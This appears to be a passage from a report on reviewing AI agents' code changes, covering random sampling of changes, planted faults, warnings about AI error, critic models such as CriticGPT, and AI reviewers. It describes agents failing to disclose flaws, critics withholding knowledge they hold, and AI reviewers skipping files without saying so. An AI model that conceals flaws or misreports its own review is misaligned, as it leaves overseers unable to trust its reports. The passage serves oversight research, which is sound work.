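McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When a second contractor reviewed such answers without help, they found serious problems in 6% of them. When people instead reviewed "flawless" answers in which an AI critic had reported a problem, they confirmed a serious problem in 24%. Most of the answers were not code, so the percentages won't carry over directly to code review. But a review was four times as likely to find a serious problem when the critic had picked out the answer, and this is the main objection to choosing changes at random.

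A team can estimate the share of flaws an agent discloses by reviewing a random sample of changes, because every change has a known chance of selection. Targeted review can't provide this estimate. Suppose a team fully reviews 100 random changes in which the agent disclosed 10 flaws, and the reviewers find four more. The disclosure rate appears to be 10 out of 14, or 71%, but this is too high if the reviewers also missed some flaws. If they catch only 60% of the undisclosed flaws, the four they found imply a total of between six and seven, and the estimated disclosure rate falls to about 60%.

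The estimate would be rough, because finding four flaws in 100 changes is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues took about 50 minutes to review a short piece of code, and at that speed 100 reviews would take more than 80 hours. A team could use the time better by sampling risky code more heavily and correcting for that in the estimate. It would also need to repeat the reviews whenever it switched models, since the old disclosure rate might no longer apply.

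### Planted faults

To correct for the undisclosed flaws that reviewers miss, a team needs to know what share they catch. It can measure this by adding known faults to changes, leaving them out of the agent's reports and recording whether reviewers find them. Whether disclosure does net harm depends on this catch rate.

McAleese and colleagues did this on a large scale. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had found it in review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code, so the researchers could measure how often a second person caught a known bug.

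In that study, planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than natural ones, so a catch rate measured with them could be too low. Flaws that the same agent failed to report and that were discovered later would make better test material. The number of faults also limits what a team can learn. With 40 planted faults and a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. That is just precise enough to distinguish 60% from the 43% at which disclosure became harmful in the earlier example with 30 disclosed flaws, but not to detect a smaller drop reliably.

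Planted faults might also keep reviewers alert. In the search for tools in cluttered images, people missed fewer targets when targets were common. But a team would have to plant many faults to get this benefit. In the earlier example with 10 undisclosed flaws among 910 functions, it would have to add about 80 faults to make one function in ten faulty. Reviewers would then spend most of their effort on faults their colleagues had planted.

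A planted fault could go live, so the software that inserts it must remove it before anyone can merge the change, even if the reviewer approves. Reviewers may also resent being tested. Telling them in advance and reporting results for the whole team would reduce the resentment. Reviewers who know about the tests may also search harder, which is welcome but may make the measured catch rate higher than the rate before the tests began.

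### General warnings

A notice that AI can make mistakes takes almost no effort to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether such notices work in three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong only on the ten with one particular mix of cells.

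| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors on images where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | No accuracy figure | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning about errors and bias | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning about errors and bias | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
| | General warning, but no AI help | 4% |

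In Experiment 1, the only statistically significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The general warning significantly reduced errors in Experiment 2, but when Experiment 3 repeated the test, the warning made no significant difference while people had the AI's help. People working alone almost never got these images wrong, so the AI's bad advice caused most of the errors, and the warning did little to prevent them.

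After the researchers switched the AI off in Experiment 3, people who had seen the warning made errors on 15% of these images, compared with 24% for those who had not. That difference was not statistically significant either, but Vicente and Matute still think the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI.

The AI in these experiments gave explicit wrong answers, so the results don't show how a warning affects the way people interpret silence. Specific figures might help a reviewer more than a general notice. For example, a team that had done random reviews could tell its reviewers that the agent failed to mention 7 of its last 17 flaws, and that three of those 7 involved permissions. The "20% wrong" message slightly supports using specific figures, although it did not do significantly better than "80% correct".

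### A separate AI critic

Another AI can search for flaws that the agent did not report. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to write critiques of short summaries, then asked people to find flaws in the summaries with and without the critiques. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques. In the summaries that were deliberately misleading, they found the intended flaw 50% more often.

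McAleese and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to critique code. It reads a programming question and a proposed answer, quotes suspicious passages and explains what is wrong with each. Contractors rated critiques on whether they caught a known bug, left out serious problems or included invented ones. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings, then trained the critic to score well on it. On code with natural errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. Models also caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did.

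A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also invents more, and each invented bug takes up a reviewer's time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

However, the teams did not write more complete reviews than the critic alone. Contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. They rejected false warnings well but added little of what the critic had missed. Similarly, in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from ChatGPT's review barely looked beyond it. A critic can therefore create the same problem as the agent's own report, because people may assume that code is sound if the critic doesn't flag it.

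A critic model can catch flaws that the agent does not disclose. If the agent discloses 60 of 100 flaws and the critic finds half of the rest, 20 remain for the human reviewer. But if the critic tends to miss the same flaws as the agent and finds only four of the remaining 40, 36 are left, and the reviewer has two reassuring reports instead of one. Using a critic from a different developer might reduce the overlap, and planting faults in the code would show whether it had.

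Critics may also fail to mention flaws they could have identified. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from bad with how well they could explain what was wrong. They found no clear trend of the gap narrowing as models grew, and concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge they don't express. Both studies used models that are now old, and the later one used short code snippets. Today's critics are surely better at finding bugs, but they also have to review changes spread over many files.

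### Replacing the human reader with an AI

If people review code less carefully when an agent's report shows no problems, a team might prefer an AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired, has no other work waiting and can read every line. It can also review each change without any memory of the agent's earlier good changes, so a run of them won't make it less careful.

An AI reviewer can still be too trusting. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied language models that audited code using notes about it, some of which were false. Most of the models tended to check notes that raised an alarm but accept notes that offered reassurance. People show a similar pattern, searching for problems after a warning and stopping once they are reassured. The finding also strengthens the objection to coverage statements, because an AI reviewer might accept an agent's claim that it tested something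 and not look for the test.

The remedies also look similar to those for human reviewers. Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help the models, just as they often fail with people. Checking each claim against the code in a separate step, before the audit, clearly helped one of the two models that Liu and Gao tested this way. The improvement for the other was smaller and could have been due to chance. A separate check by an AI takes extra computing time, but far less human time than asking a person to do it. Withholding the agent's report is easier still, since an AI reviewer can't look at it early and won't object to reviewing the code first.

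These measures deal with written assurances, but an AI reviewer may also skip files, as agents often did on OverclaimBench, and give no hint of it in its report. If the report lists two small problems and doesn't mention permissions, the person deciding whether to merge the change faces the same question as the reviewer of the invoice change, but knows less about the code.
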